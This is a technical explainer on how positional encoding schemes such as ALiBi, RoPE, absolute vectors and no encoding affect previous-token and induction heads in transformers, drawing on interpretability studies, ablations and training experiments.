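This trick fails when a token repeats immediately, as in "X A A". At the second A, the head penalises both the current and previous tokens. If c is greater than 2m, it attends most to X and wrongly marks the second A as following X. A value of c between m and 2m avoids this error because the head then attends most to the current position, which holds the same token as the previous one. However, it also leaves more weight on the current token in ordinary text.

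ALiBi also limits how sharp a first-layer previous-token head can be. Suppose the current token follows X and then Y. The ratio of the weight on Y to the weight on X is e^(s_Y − s_X + m), where s_X and s_Y are their token-dependent scores and m is the head's slope. If X and Y trade places, the ratio of X's weight to Y's is e^(s_X − s_Y + m). The product of the two ratios is e^(2m), so they cannot both exceed e^m. With a slope of 1/2, the head cannot reliably give the previous token more than about 1.65 times the weight of the one before it. Even if it ignores the current token, it can reliably put only about 39% of its attention on the previous token in a long context.

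Such a head writes a mix of tokens in which the previous token has the largest share. Retrieval can still work, because the token right after an earlier A matches the query A better than the token two places after that A does. A steeper slope would increase the previous token's share.

### Rotary encoding

Many large language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position embedding (RoPE). It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own frequency θ, in radians per token. In the standard version, the frequencies fall gradually from 1 for the first pair to about 0.0001 for the last.

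The score for one pair shows how a head can select a distance:

1. A dot product of two arrows equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them.
2. Suppose that, before the rotation, the key's arrow is ahead of the query's by an angle φ.
3. RoPE turns the query at position i by θi and the key at position j by θj. The angle between them becomes θ(i − j) − φ, or θd − φ.
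4. If the head's weights set φ = θ, the pair contributes A·cos(θ(d − 1)), where A is the product of the two lengths.

The cosine has its maximum of 1 at d = 1. Setting φ = rθ would move the peak to distance r, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* When r = 0, the head attends to its own position.

For every frequency θ, cos(θ(d − 1)) peaks at d = 1, but only the high frequencies separate that peak clearly from its neighbours. The table shows this cosine for three frequencies. The frequency 0.931 is the second highest in Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs of dimensions.

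| Distance d | θ = 1 | θ = 0.931 | θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | −0.42 | −0.29 | 0.9998 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.998 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | −0.99 | 0.90 |

At d = 2, the contribution falls to 0.54 for θ = 1 but only to 0.99995 for θ = 0.01. To give the previous token 100 times the weight of the token two back, a head that used only θ = 1 would need an A of about 10, while a head that used only θ = 0.01 would need an A of about 92,000.

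A single high frequency has a different problem, because its cosine repeats. With θ = 1, a token at distance 45 scores almost as high as the previous token, since 44 radians is very close to seven full turns. Adding a second frequency, θ = 0.931, fixes this because it contributes −0.99 at distance 45 and nearly cancels the first. The cosines all peak at d = 1 but almost never peak together at other distances, so their sum is clearly highest at d = 1.

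Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any fixed context length, a rotary head can bring its attention weight on the previous token as close to 1 as desired if A is large enough. In their construction, every position has the same query and the same key before rotation, so the score depends only on distance. The construction works because the cosine equals exactly 1 at a distance of one token and at no other whole-number distance. The proof does not show whether trained models find such a solution.

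### Previous-token heads in trained rotary models

Rotary encoding rotates pairs of query and key components, each pair at its own frequency. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of these pairs in Gemma 7B over ten Shakespeare quotations. A pair's length limits how much its frequency can affect the attention score. In most heads, the low-frequency pairs were the longest, and the high-frequency pairs had lengths close to zero. The main exceptions were in the first and last layers.

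Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for using high frequencies. One was a previous-token head, and the other attended to its own position. The researchers could not explain the second head's purpose, since the residual stream already carries a token's information forward at its own position, and they suggest the head may be an accident of training. A third type of head combined position and content, attending to the previous token if it was an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text.

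The same researchers trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models without rotating some of the dimension pairs that RoPE normally rotates, and measured their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better).

| Encoding | Perplexity on Wiki | Perplexity on FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Highest quarter of frequencies only | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All except the highest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
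| Full RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |

The highest quarter of RoPE frequencies alone closes most of the perplexity gap between no encoding and full RoPE. A model without that quarter also does almost as well as full RoPE, though its highest frequency is only about 0.1 radians per token. High frequencies therefore make a sharp previous-token head easy to build, but a model can reach a similar loss without the highest ones. Perplexity covers all kinds of prediction, so these figures don't show whether removing those frequencies hurt induction.

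*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on single heads. If a head always attends a fixed number of tokens back, the high values in its attention matrix lie on a line parallel to the diagonal, which the researchers call a slash. A previous-token head is a slash with an offset of one. Using 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens, they searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for heads that put at least 10% of their attention, on average, at one fixed offset. All three models had such heads at offsets below five.

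The pattern did not depend on meaningful text. On 500 prompts of random tokens, most of the same heads had similar or higher average scores, and few scores fell below half their original value. The researchers conclude that slash heads are intrinsic to the architecture, but their test shows only that the heads apply the same rule to any input. Training still produced the weights that implement the rule.

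The way these heads work matches the construction by Barbero and colleagues. In each of the three models, the slash heads had either queries or keys that were nearly the same for every token before rotation. On average, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the total squared size of the queries or of the keys. The score therefore follows the formula

Σ A_l cos(θ_l · d + φ_l)

with one term for each frequency, and amplitudes A_l and angles φ_l that barely change from token to token. Setting φ_l = −θ_l gives the previous-token head derived above.

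Cheng and colleagues also traced how the queries and keys become so similar in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings share a common component, so they lie roughly on a cone around one direction, and the head's query and key matrices pick out that direction. In Qwen, they attribute the similarity to a large constant vector that the model adds to each query and key. In both cases, a head can link what the tokens share to a distance instead of learning a separate association for every token. Under this condition, a relative scheme would avoid the problem with unseen tokens.

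To find out which frequencies matter, they divided the frequencies into high, medium and low bands, stopped rotating about 10% of all frequencies, taken from one band at a time, and measured the slash scores again. Removing high frequencies lowered the scores most in all three models. Removing medium ones had a mild effect, and removing low ones had the least. This test intervenes on the heads, so it is stronger evidence for the role of high frequencies than the lengths measured in Gemma.

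The paper also proves that gradient descent produces such a head in a two-layer rotary transformer trained on in-context linear regression. The two layers learn the usual association and retrieval steps. The proof assumes that the embeddings lie on a cone and that the cosines add up to a sharp spike at a single distance. It also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other, with most of the weights fixed. These conditions are sufficient for the head to form, but may not be necessary.

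### No positional encoding

Without any positional encoding, a first-layer head cannot be a previous-token head. In the sequences A B C and B A C, the head at C gives the same two earlier tokens the same scores, so its output is the same whether A or B came last. Barbero and colleagues give a different proof, using a start marker followed by the same token twice. At the last position, the two copies receive equal weight because their keys are identical, so the previous token gets at most half the weight.

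Without a positional encoding, the model can infer order only from the fact that each position attends to itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The number of positions it can attend to therefore gives its place in the sequence. Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP) can recover every position this way if the sequence begins with a start marker. Wang and Sato use this result to show that a three-layer transformer with no positional encoding can perform induction.

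The construction reserves three extra numbers in each embedding. One is always 1, the next is 1 for the start marker and 0 for all other tokens, and the last starts at 0 and will hold the position. The layers then work as follows:

1. **Layer 1 finds the position.** Its head uses the constant to give every visible position the same score, so it averages over all of them. At position t, the average of the start-marker number is 1/t, because one of t positions has a 1. At position 4, for example, it is 0.25. The MLP converts 1/t into t and writes it to the reserved place.
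2. **Layer 2 performs association.** The positions are now in the residual stream, so a head can attend one back, as it would with absolute vectors. For example, the query could carry t − 1 and the key both s and s², where s is the position of the key. The score 2(t − 1)s − s² is highest at s = t − 1.
3. **Layer 3 performs retrieval**, by matching the marks against the current token.

The positional encoding therefore does what would otherwise take an additional layer. The construction shows that three layers are enough, but does not rule out two.

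Training may also have trouble finding this solution. The difference between 1/t and 1/(t + 1) is about 0.0001 at position 100 and 0.000001 at position 1,000, so the MLP has to separate values that get closer together as t grows. The proof relies on a theorem that a large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function, and Barbero and colleagues consider this reliance a practical limitation. Their Gemma model with no positional encoding had the highest perplexity on both datasets despite having many more than three layers, so depth alone did not make up for the missing encoding.

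## Positional encoding, the two routes to induction and the speed of formation

Models can perform induction through K-composition, in which a previous-token head marks each token with information about the one before it, and a later head uses these marks to find the right token. Models that add position vectors to their embeddings can also use pointer arithmetic, which needs no previous-token head. Positional encoding therefore affects which circuits a model can build, and a few recent experiments suggest that it also affects how long they take to form.

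### Pointer arithmetic

An induction circuit has to match the current token to an earlier copy and step from that copy to the token after it. K-composition does the step first, using the information that previous-token heads write, and then the match. Pointer arithmetic, which uses Q-composition, does them in the opposite order.

On the sequence X A B C A, the two routes work as follows.

| | K-composition | Pointer arithmetic |
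|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier head attends | From position 3 to position 2, one back | From position 5 to position 2, the earlier A |
| What it copies | The token A, to position 3 | The position label 2, to position 5 |
| Induction head's query at position 5 | "A" | "position 3", from 2 + 1 |
| Matching key at position 3 | "preceded by A" | "position 3" |
| What the induction head copies | B | B |

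The earlier head in the pointer route is a duplicate-token head, which attends to copies of the current token and needs no positional information to find them. The induction head does need positional information, because it has to turn the vector for one position into the vector for the next, such as position 2 into position 3. That takes the same kind of lookup table or rotation that a previous-token head needs under absolute vectors, so pointer arithmetic moves the positional computation to the later head without reducing it.

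The route also weakens when a token recurs often. At position 5, the token A matches itself as well as the copy at position 2. If the duplicate-token head splits its attention evenly, it writes ½p₂ + ½p₅, and a shift of one turns this into ½p₃ + ½p₆. The induction head cannot attend to position 6, which is in the future, so only position 3 matches, at half strength. With nine earlier copies of A and perpendicular position vectors, each of the nine tokens that followed them would match at a tenth of full strength. K-composition avoids this loss because each of those nine tokens carries its own full-strength mark.

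The position label can be something other than a number in a sequence. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) shows that an influential model of how people recall lists of words has nearly the same structure. In that model, each word is linked to a slowly drifting "context" vector, which serves as the position label. A word retrieves the context in which it last appeared, and the updated context then cues the word that came next.

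### Why the route needs positions in the residual stream

The induction head can add one to a position only if the earlier head can copy that position. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, heads receive position information only for computing queries and keys, so a duplicate-token head can copy nothing from position 2 except the identity of A, which position 5 already has. Relative vectors, ALiBi and RoPE also prevent the earlier head from copying a position.

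A model could in principle get around this by computing positions and writing them to the residual stream, as in the three-layer construction with no positional encoding. According to *Induction heads—illustrated*, a guide to the circuit, there was no evidence at the time of any model using such positions for pointer arithmetic. The guide also states that Q-composition heads form less easily than K-composition heads, but it gives no measurements.

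### Which route GPT-2 uses

GPT-2 adds learned position vectors to its embeddings, so it could form induction heads by either route. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 in a short passage without figures. GPT-2 small has the first half of this route. Three of the twelve heads in its first layer attend to copies of the current token, and one of them spreads its attention almost evenly over all the copies. That head's output is roughly the token's own embedding plus the average of the copies' position vectors. Since the token's embedding is already present, only the position information is new. At least one neuron in the first MLP layer responds to it, firing more strongly when the copies are further back. This doesn't establish that induction heads also use the positions.

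There is better evidence that GPT-2 small relies on K-composition, some of it from damaging the position vectors. When every block of ten neighbouring positions gets the same vector, the average of the original ten, the model's output hardly changes. After about a dozen examples of repeating a string, it can still repeat " apple orange" or " orange apple", starting with the correct word with about 99% probability in either case. Performance begins to break down only when the blocks reach 50 to 100 positions.

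Under this averaging, the first-layer duplicate-token heads could point only to a block of ten tokens, which is too coarse to find the token after a particular copy. The repetition in this test therefore can't depend on pointers that those heads make from the input vectors. A duplicate-token head in a later layer could still copy positions that the model had computed itself.

The main previous-token heads also survive the averaging. In the usual numbering, which counts layers and heads from zero, they are heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11. They survive because they don't look up the previous position in a table of position vectors:

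1. Some heads in the early layers attend roughly evenly to everything before them. Since a token can attend only backwards, their output contains information about how much text came before, which gives the model a second, finer signal of position.
2. Heads 2.2 and 3.3 give higher scores to later positions, and the causal mask removes the tokens after the current one.
3. These heads also give a low score to any token identical to the current one, which rules out the current position. The highest remaining score is at the previous token. A previous-token head under ALiBi needs the same trick.
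4. Head 4.11 combines the output of these rougher heads into a much sharper pattern. The second most attended distance gets about a third as much attention as the previous token in heads 2.2 and 3.3, but only 1% as much in head 4.11.

Averaging the refined position signal in blocks of ten just before layer 2 badly damages head 2.2. Doing the same just before layer 4 barely affects head 4.11, which relies mostly on the output of the earlier heads.

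An intervention on head 4.11 of GPT-2 small gives evidence that the head contributes to induction. When the model is repeating " ninja turtle pirate" and has just produced " ninja", it gives " turtle" a probability of 99%. Changing the head's attention so that it marks " pirate" as the token after " ninja", and doubling the head's output, raises " pirate" to 65% and lowers " turtle" to 26%. The prediction shifts to the marked token, as K-composition requires, although this result required doubling the output.

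The weights support the same conclusion. *Talking Heads* (2024) treats head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 as an example of K-composition. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) measured how well the QK circuit of each of three induction heads aligns with what each earlier head writes. Head 4.11 ranked first for all three, out of 60 earlier heads for two of them and 72 for the third. In Pythia-410m, which uses rotary encoding, the main previous-token head also ranked first for all three induction heads tested. The two models therefore implement the retrieval step in the same way, although they encode position differently.

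### A rotational signature under RoPE

Li's July 2026 preprint is mainly about how positional encoding shapes the weights of previous-token heads. It treats the QK circuit as a single matrix, M = W_QᵀW_K, so that the score from position i to position j is xᵢᵀMxⱼ before any positional adjustment. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, whose score stays the same when the two vectors are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. A head can attend to similar tokens using only the symmetric part.

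The eigenvalues of M carry further information. Real eigenvalues correspond to stretching or flipping along fixed directions, and complex ones correspond to rotation. Li measures the amount of rotation as

D = Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|

where the sums run over all eigenvalues λ and Im λ is the imaginary part. D is zero for a matrix without rotation and about 0.61 for a random matrix of the kind found in an untrained head.

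Li computed D for every head in seven pretrained models and found where each model's five strongest previous-token heads ranked among all its heads.

| Model | Positional encoding | Median percentile of D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 89 |
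| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 79 |

The strongest previous-token heads are among the most rotational heads in the RoPE models and among the least rotational in the others. The split is the same with the top one, three or ten heads instead of the top five. Head size doesn't explain it, since GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have 64-dimensional heads. BLOOM's heads look like those of the models with absolute positional embeddings. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which adds its distance penalty outside the QK matrix, so the matrix has no positional information to encode.

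Seven models is a small sample. If encoding made no difference, the three RoPE models would take the top three places by chance in one of 35 arrangements. This gives a p-value of 0.029, the lowest possible with seven models split this way. Only one model uses ALiBi, and only one applies RoPE to all dimensions.

### Removing the rotation

A correlation between rotation and previous-token attention doesn't show that the heads need the rotation, so Li removed it. Under RoPE, a pair of dimensions with frequency θ contributes A·cos(θd − φ) to the score at distance d, which expands to

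A cos φ cos θd + A sin φ sin θd

The first term is the same for one token back and one token ahead. Only the sine term, which Li set to zero, differs between the two directions. For a single pair with θ = φ = 1 and A = 1, the scores at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 0.54, 1 and 0.54. Without the sine term they become 0.54, 0.29 and −0.22, so the current token now scores higher than the previous one.

Li did this to every head in the three RoPE models, one at a time, and measured the loss on repeated random tokens. In Pythia-410m, the largest effect came from head 5.2, which had the highest previous-token score of the model's 384 heads. Removing it raised the induction loss from 0.52 to 2.24, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 59% to 11%. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest effect again came from the top previous-token head, and the loss rose from 0.56 to 1.11. In Llama-3-8B,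 it came from the second-ranked head, and the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.91. Llama's top-ranked head is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to feed the induction heads.

For between 92% and 99% of heads, ablation changed the induction loss by less than 0.01. These included other strong previous-token heads, perhaps because several heads can do the same job. The preprint's abstract says the ablation eliminates induction, which overstates the result. Pythia-410m's loss after the ablation was 2.24, while uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8, so the model still completes many of the repeats.

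### When the signature appears

Li followed the heads in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m through 22 of each model's published training snapshots. For the first half a billion tokens, every head looked like a random matrix. Between steps 512 and 1,000, or roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens, the share of attention that the main previous-token head put on the previous token rose from 37% to 95% in both models. Induction, K-composition wiring and the gain from repeated context followed by about 4 billion tokens.

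In the same interval, the rotational content of the head that became the previous-token head rose from the bottom 4% of heads at step 512 to the top 10% by step 1,000, measured as the share of its rotary content in the sine term. The snapshots are too far apart to show whether the weights or the behaviour changed first. Before the circuit formed, the weights did not reliably indicate which head would become the previous-token head.

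The rest of the pattern took much longer to develop. Over the rest of training, up to 300 billion tokens, the median D across all heads fell from 0.61 to about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other, while the previous-token heads kept their D values. The previous-token heads therefore rank high in the finished model mostly because the other heads lost their rotation, which is why Li calls the signature a fingerprint and not a blueprint.

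The formation window overlaps with the phase change that Olsson and colleagues found at 1 to 3 billion tokens in models with a different positional scheme. The two sets of models also differ in data, size and training schedule, so we can't tell from the overlap whether induction heads form faster or slower with RoPE.

### Training with parts of the circuit forbidden

To compare formation times directly, Li trained two-layer attention-only models with a width of 128 and four heads per layer. In each training sequence, a random rule assigns a successor to every token. The next token follows the rule 90% of the time and is random otherwise. Because the rule changes with every sequence, a model can predict well only by finding what followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

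Li compared learned absolute vectors with RoPE, with and without penalties on the weights. One penalty pushed the QK matrix towards symmetry. The other, which only makes sense under RoPE, removed the sine term. Li trained each combination with five random seeds.

| Encoding | Penalty | Steps until induction formed | Relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | 600 | 1 |
| Absolute | Symmetric QK matrix | 1,740 | 2.9 |
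| RoPE | None | 940 | 1 |
| RoPE | Symmetric QK matrix | about 1,560 | 1.66 |
| RoPE | No sine term | about 1,320 | 1.4 |

Every combination ended with strong previous-token and induction heads and reached the lowest loss the task allows. Without penalties, all five RoPE runs took longer than all five runs with absolute positional encoding, by about 57% on average. The penalties delayed the circuit in every case.

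The 2.9-fold delay was the largest, and it contradicted the prediction Li had recorded before the runs. With absolute vectors, the quickest solution uses a non-symmetric matrix that matches each position to the one before it. A symmetric matrix can't favour the previous position over the next one, but it can still work because the causal mask hides the next one. The model did find this symmetric solution, but more slowly.

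RoPE models can get around the symmetry penalty more easily. The matrix M contains only the cosine terms of the rotary pairs, so a head can make it symmetric and still use the sine terms to attend backwards. The trained heads did this, and their attention by distance was indistinguishable from that of the unpenalised models. Without the sine terms, the RoPE models used the cosine terms alone to form a different pattern, which still peaked at the previous token.

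The ablation removes the sine term from a trained Pythia model, which damages a circuit that came to depend on the term during training. The training experiment instead tests whether a small model can learn without the term from the start, and finds that it does.

The sizes of the delays are less certain than their direction. Li did no run with an unrelated penalty, so part of each delay may come from having a second objective. The models are also tiny, attention-only and trained on one synthetic task, and the preprint has a single author. The toy models don't reproduce every feature of the pretrained ones. Small absolute models first reach an antisymmetric solution, whereas the previous-token heads of GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo are close to symmetric. Li suggests that a thousand times more training data accounts for the difference, but this hasn't been tested.

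### Whether relative encodings are worse for induction

Few other experiments test how positional encoding affects induction. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier studies of the induction circuit neglected RoPE. The study closest to Li's grid is *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent work that the preprint cites. Huang, Roth and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences of eight labelled items followed by an unlabelled one, for which the model has to give the label of the matching item. The model can do this by attending to the label after the matching item, which is a form of induction, or by memorising during training which label belongs to which class.

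One study compared absolute position vectors, RoPE, ALiBi and a hybrid of absolute vectors and RoPE, training each model to convergence and testing it on new or relabelled classes. Absolute vectors gave the highest accuracy. The two relative schemes, RoPE and ALiBi, had similar, lower accuracy, and the hybrid was in between. Previous-token and induction heads were weaker and more diffuse under the relative schemes. Across runs with different data, the strength of first-layer previous-token attention correlated with accuracy at 0.72, the highest correlation of any measurement in the study.

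The gap narrowed as the number of classes in the training data grew, because more classes make memorising harder. With enough classes and eight items in the context, all four encodings could reach near-perfect accuracy. This would fit with Li's timings, since if the circuit takes longer to form under RoPE, memorising has more time to reduce the loss first, unless the data make memorising hard. Huang and colleagues didn't measure formation time, so their results can't confirm this explanation. They suggest that RoPE lacks the discrete positional cues that make a previous-token head easy to learn.

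These results seem to contradict those of Wang and Sato, whose models learned the previous-token pattern far better with relative vectors than with absolute ones. Sequence length probably explains much of the disagreement. Eight labelled items and a query make only 17 tokens, so an absolute model has to learn just 16 associations between neighbouring positions, but Wang and Sato's absolute model failed mostly beyond position 128. The relative schemes also differ, since Wang and Sato used neither RoPE nor ALiBi. Absolute vectors may have an advantage only in short contexts, but nobody in these studies tested how formation time varies with context length.

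None of the positional encodings in these experiments prevented induction. Larger RoPE models also form the circuit. When Huang and colleagues disabled the five strongest previous-token heads and the five strongest induction heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reads images and text, accuracy on an image-labelling task fell from 0.74 to 0.56 (chance is 0.50). The choice of encoding does rule out some routes to induction. For example, a model with no positional encoding cannot form the standard two-layer circuit.

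## Induction heads in models with and without MLPs

Li's two-layer models had no MLPs, while those of Huang and colleagues had them, and both formed induction heads. The basic circuit does not need MLPs because its association and retrieval steps both move information between positions, and an MLP works on each position separately.

### Two heads without an MLP

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove that two attention layers with one head each and no MLP can approximate an induction head as closely as desired. They first write the ideal induction head as a formula. If x_s is the vector of the token at position s, and L is the last position, the ideal output is

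Σ_s x_s · softmax(x_Lᵀ W x_{s−1})

where s runs from 2 to L − 1 and the softmax is taken over the same positions. The score compares the current token with the token before position s, using a similarity matrix W. If A has appeared three times, followed by B, B and C, and W strongly favours identical tokens, the output is two-thirds B and one-third C. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky defined the task differently, counting only the most recent copy.

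The two-head model works as follows:

1. Each position's vector has two halves. One holds the token at that position, and the other starts empty.
2. The first-layer head ignores the tokens and scores them only by distance, giving −p(d − 1) to the token d places back. It cannot attend to its own position. At least 1 − e^(−p) of its attention goes to the previous token, which it copies into the empty half.
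3. The second-layer head ignores position and performs the retrieval step. It reads its keys from the half that the first head filled, and its queries and values from the other half.

The error is at most a constant times e^(−p), however long the sequence is. With p = 5, less than 1% of the first head's attention goes to tokens other than the previous one. This positional scheme is a variant of ALiBi in which the model learns the slope p and tokens cannot attend to themselves.

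The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, and experiments show that training can find them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* trains a model with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs on lists of item-label pairs, each followed by one item whose label the model has to give. The trained weights implement the standard two-head circuit. The paper describes MLPs as "neither necessary nor useful" for this task.

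### What MLPs can add

Real induction heads often match more than one preceding token, and this does not require MLPs either. Wang and colleagues prove that two attention layers without MLPs can match the last n − 1 tokens if the first layer has enough heads, and the number needed grows in proportion to n. The extra heads gather the tokens one back, two back and so on into each position. An MLP can replace some of these heads. For example, the single-head construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* uses an MLP to compute the query summary that would otherwise need a second head.

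MLPs become more useful when the head has to match tokens that are similar in some complicated way. Queries and keys are linear functions of their positions' vectors, so an attention score can measure only some kinds of similarity. Suppose each token is represented by a single number, and the head should attend to the earlier number closest to the current one. If the current number is a and an earlier one is b, the product ab doesn't work as a score. For a = 3, it keeps rising with b, so 10 gets a higher score than 3. If an MLP has already written b² at each earlier position, the head can instead compute 2ab − b², which is highest when b = a. For a = 3, this score is 9 at b = 3, 8 at b = 2 or 4, and −40 at b = 10.

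Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With MLPs, two layers can approximate an induction head that uses any sufficiently well-behaved similarity function. They suggest that such a head could match antonyms as well as synonyms. Their bound on the error grows with the length of the context and shrinks as the MLPs get wider. If α, which describes how well-behaved the function is, equals 1, keeping the bound constant requires the MLP's width to grow as the context length to the power 4/3. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, so a narrower MLP may be enough in practice.

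Large models contain heads with looser matching rules. Olsson and colleagues tested one in their 13-billion-parameter model on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". Each label depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. From the colons, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. It also passed the test on repeated random tokens, with a prefix-matching score of 0.94 and a copying score of 0.69. Earlier layers may give the head a representation of each word's category, possibly through their MLPs, but the researchers did not trace how.

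MLPs can also store what usually follows a token across the training set, which depends only on the current token and so requires no communication between positions. An attention-only model makes most of these predictions through the direct path from the embedding to the logits, so the embedding has to both identify the token for the attention heads and encode what tends to follow it. An MLP can convert the embedding into a separate vector for prediction, which leaves the embedding freer to identify the token for the heads. This would change what the rest of the model has to do while the induction circuit forms, but not the circuit itself.

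### The paired series

Olsson and colleagues trained two series of small models, one without MLPs (the layer sweep described earlier) and one with them. Both had one to six layers, with the same width, number of heads and training text. In each series, every model with more than one layer went through the phase change, and the one-layer model did not. An MLP therefore does not make up for a missing attention layer. The phase change developed in the same way when they trained both series on a dataset of internet books.

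The two series differ more in how confidently the researchers could attribute in-context learning to induction heads. Their strongest evidence came from ablating (removing) individual heads. They ran each model once to record every attention pattern, then again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to keep their recorded patterns. This measures the removed head's effect on the output, both directly and through the values of later heads, but not its effect on where later heads attend.

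Results from models without MLPs are fairly easy to interpret because, with the attention patterns fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads and the direct path, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The direct path depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. Nearly all of it came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens are predictable both from general statistics and from the context, so when a removal damages the general prediction, the context can improve the prediction more.

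In models with MLPs, the heads' contributions don't add up as simply. Removing a head changes the input to every later MLP, which may disrupt neurons that never used the head's information. An MLP might also rely on two heads but work well enough with either, so removing one would have little effect. The researchers therefore graded their evidence differently for the two series. The table shows the grade of the strongest evidence for each claim.

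| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The large models have no ablation results because ablating them would take too much compute. Each ablation takes longer in a larger model, and there are more heads to remove, so the total compute grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. By this rule, a full set of ablations for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much compute as one for the smallest full-scale model, which has 13 million parameters.

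The researchers also checked the weights in both series, measuring how strongly each head's QK circuit matches the current token with what previous-token heads have written. This measurement covers only the route from the embeddings through an earlier attention head. Models with MLPs also have routes through the MLPs, and the researchers said they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in such models.

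### Anomalies and redundancy

Two results from the MLP series do not fit the overall pattern. In most of the small models, a few induction heads stand out sharply in the ablation results, but the effects are far more diffuse in the four-layer model with MLPs. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head has the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues list both results as unexplained.

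The anomalies may have nothing to do with MLPs. The six-layer attention-only model also has one, a head that appears in the second half of training. It is not an induction head, but removing it looks like reversing the phase change. The researchers trained each model only once, so a repeat run might not show the same anomalies.

A diffuse result could also mean that several heads perform the same function. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, showed this in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in its second layer. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the third character's label. The researchers chose the labels at random for each sequence, so the model could find the answer only in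 the context. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, as it guessed between the two labels, then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

Every second-layer head showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest head lowered the score by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. But when the researchers removed all seven of the others and kept the strongest, the model still scored about 98%. Ablating one head at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, can therefore underestimate what each head can do, because the remaining heads can do nearly the whole job without it.

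The first layer showed the same redundancy. Singh and colleagues identified three previous-token heads, each of which could alone lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance accuracy. The textbook circuit has one head of each kind, but in this model several previous-token heads fed several induction heads. Because this redundancy arose without MLPs, finding that ablation effects are spread across many components in a model with MLPs does not by itself show that the MLPs have taken over part of the heads' function.

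### Induction heads and few-shot learning in larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, extended the ablations to 12 public models with MLPs, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as translating a word. They measured few-shot accuracy (how often the model answers correctly after ten worked examples) and the loss-based in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues.

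The results differed between the two measures. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads did, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. On the loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no clear effect beyond that of removing random heads.

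These findings give some support to the claim that induction heads drive the improvement in loss over a long context in models with MLPs, but the absence of the effect in the smallest models counts against it. Some of the disagreement between the studies may come from their ablation methods rather than from the models. Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average and let later attention patterns change, while Olsson and colleagues replaced it with zero and froze the patterns.

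### Where in the model the heads form

In models with more than two layers, induction heads can form in any layer after the first, and their position varies with the model's depth and whether it has MLPs.

In the attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed in the last layer, even in the six-layer model. In the series with MLPs, they formed more in the second-to-last layer in the five- and six-layer models. This is the clearest evidence that MLPs affect where the heads form, because the two series match in other respects, but each model was trained only once.

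The researchers do not explain the shift. A head in the last layer of an attention-only model can use the output of every earlier layer and writes directly to the logits. In a model with MLPs, a head one layer earlier is followed by another layer that can process what it copied, which may be an advantage.

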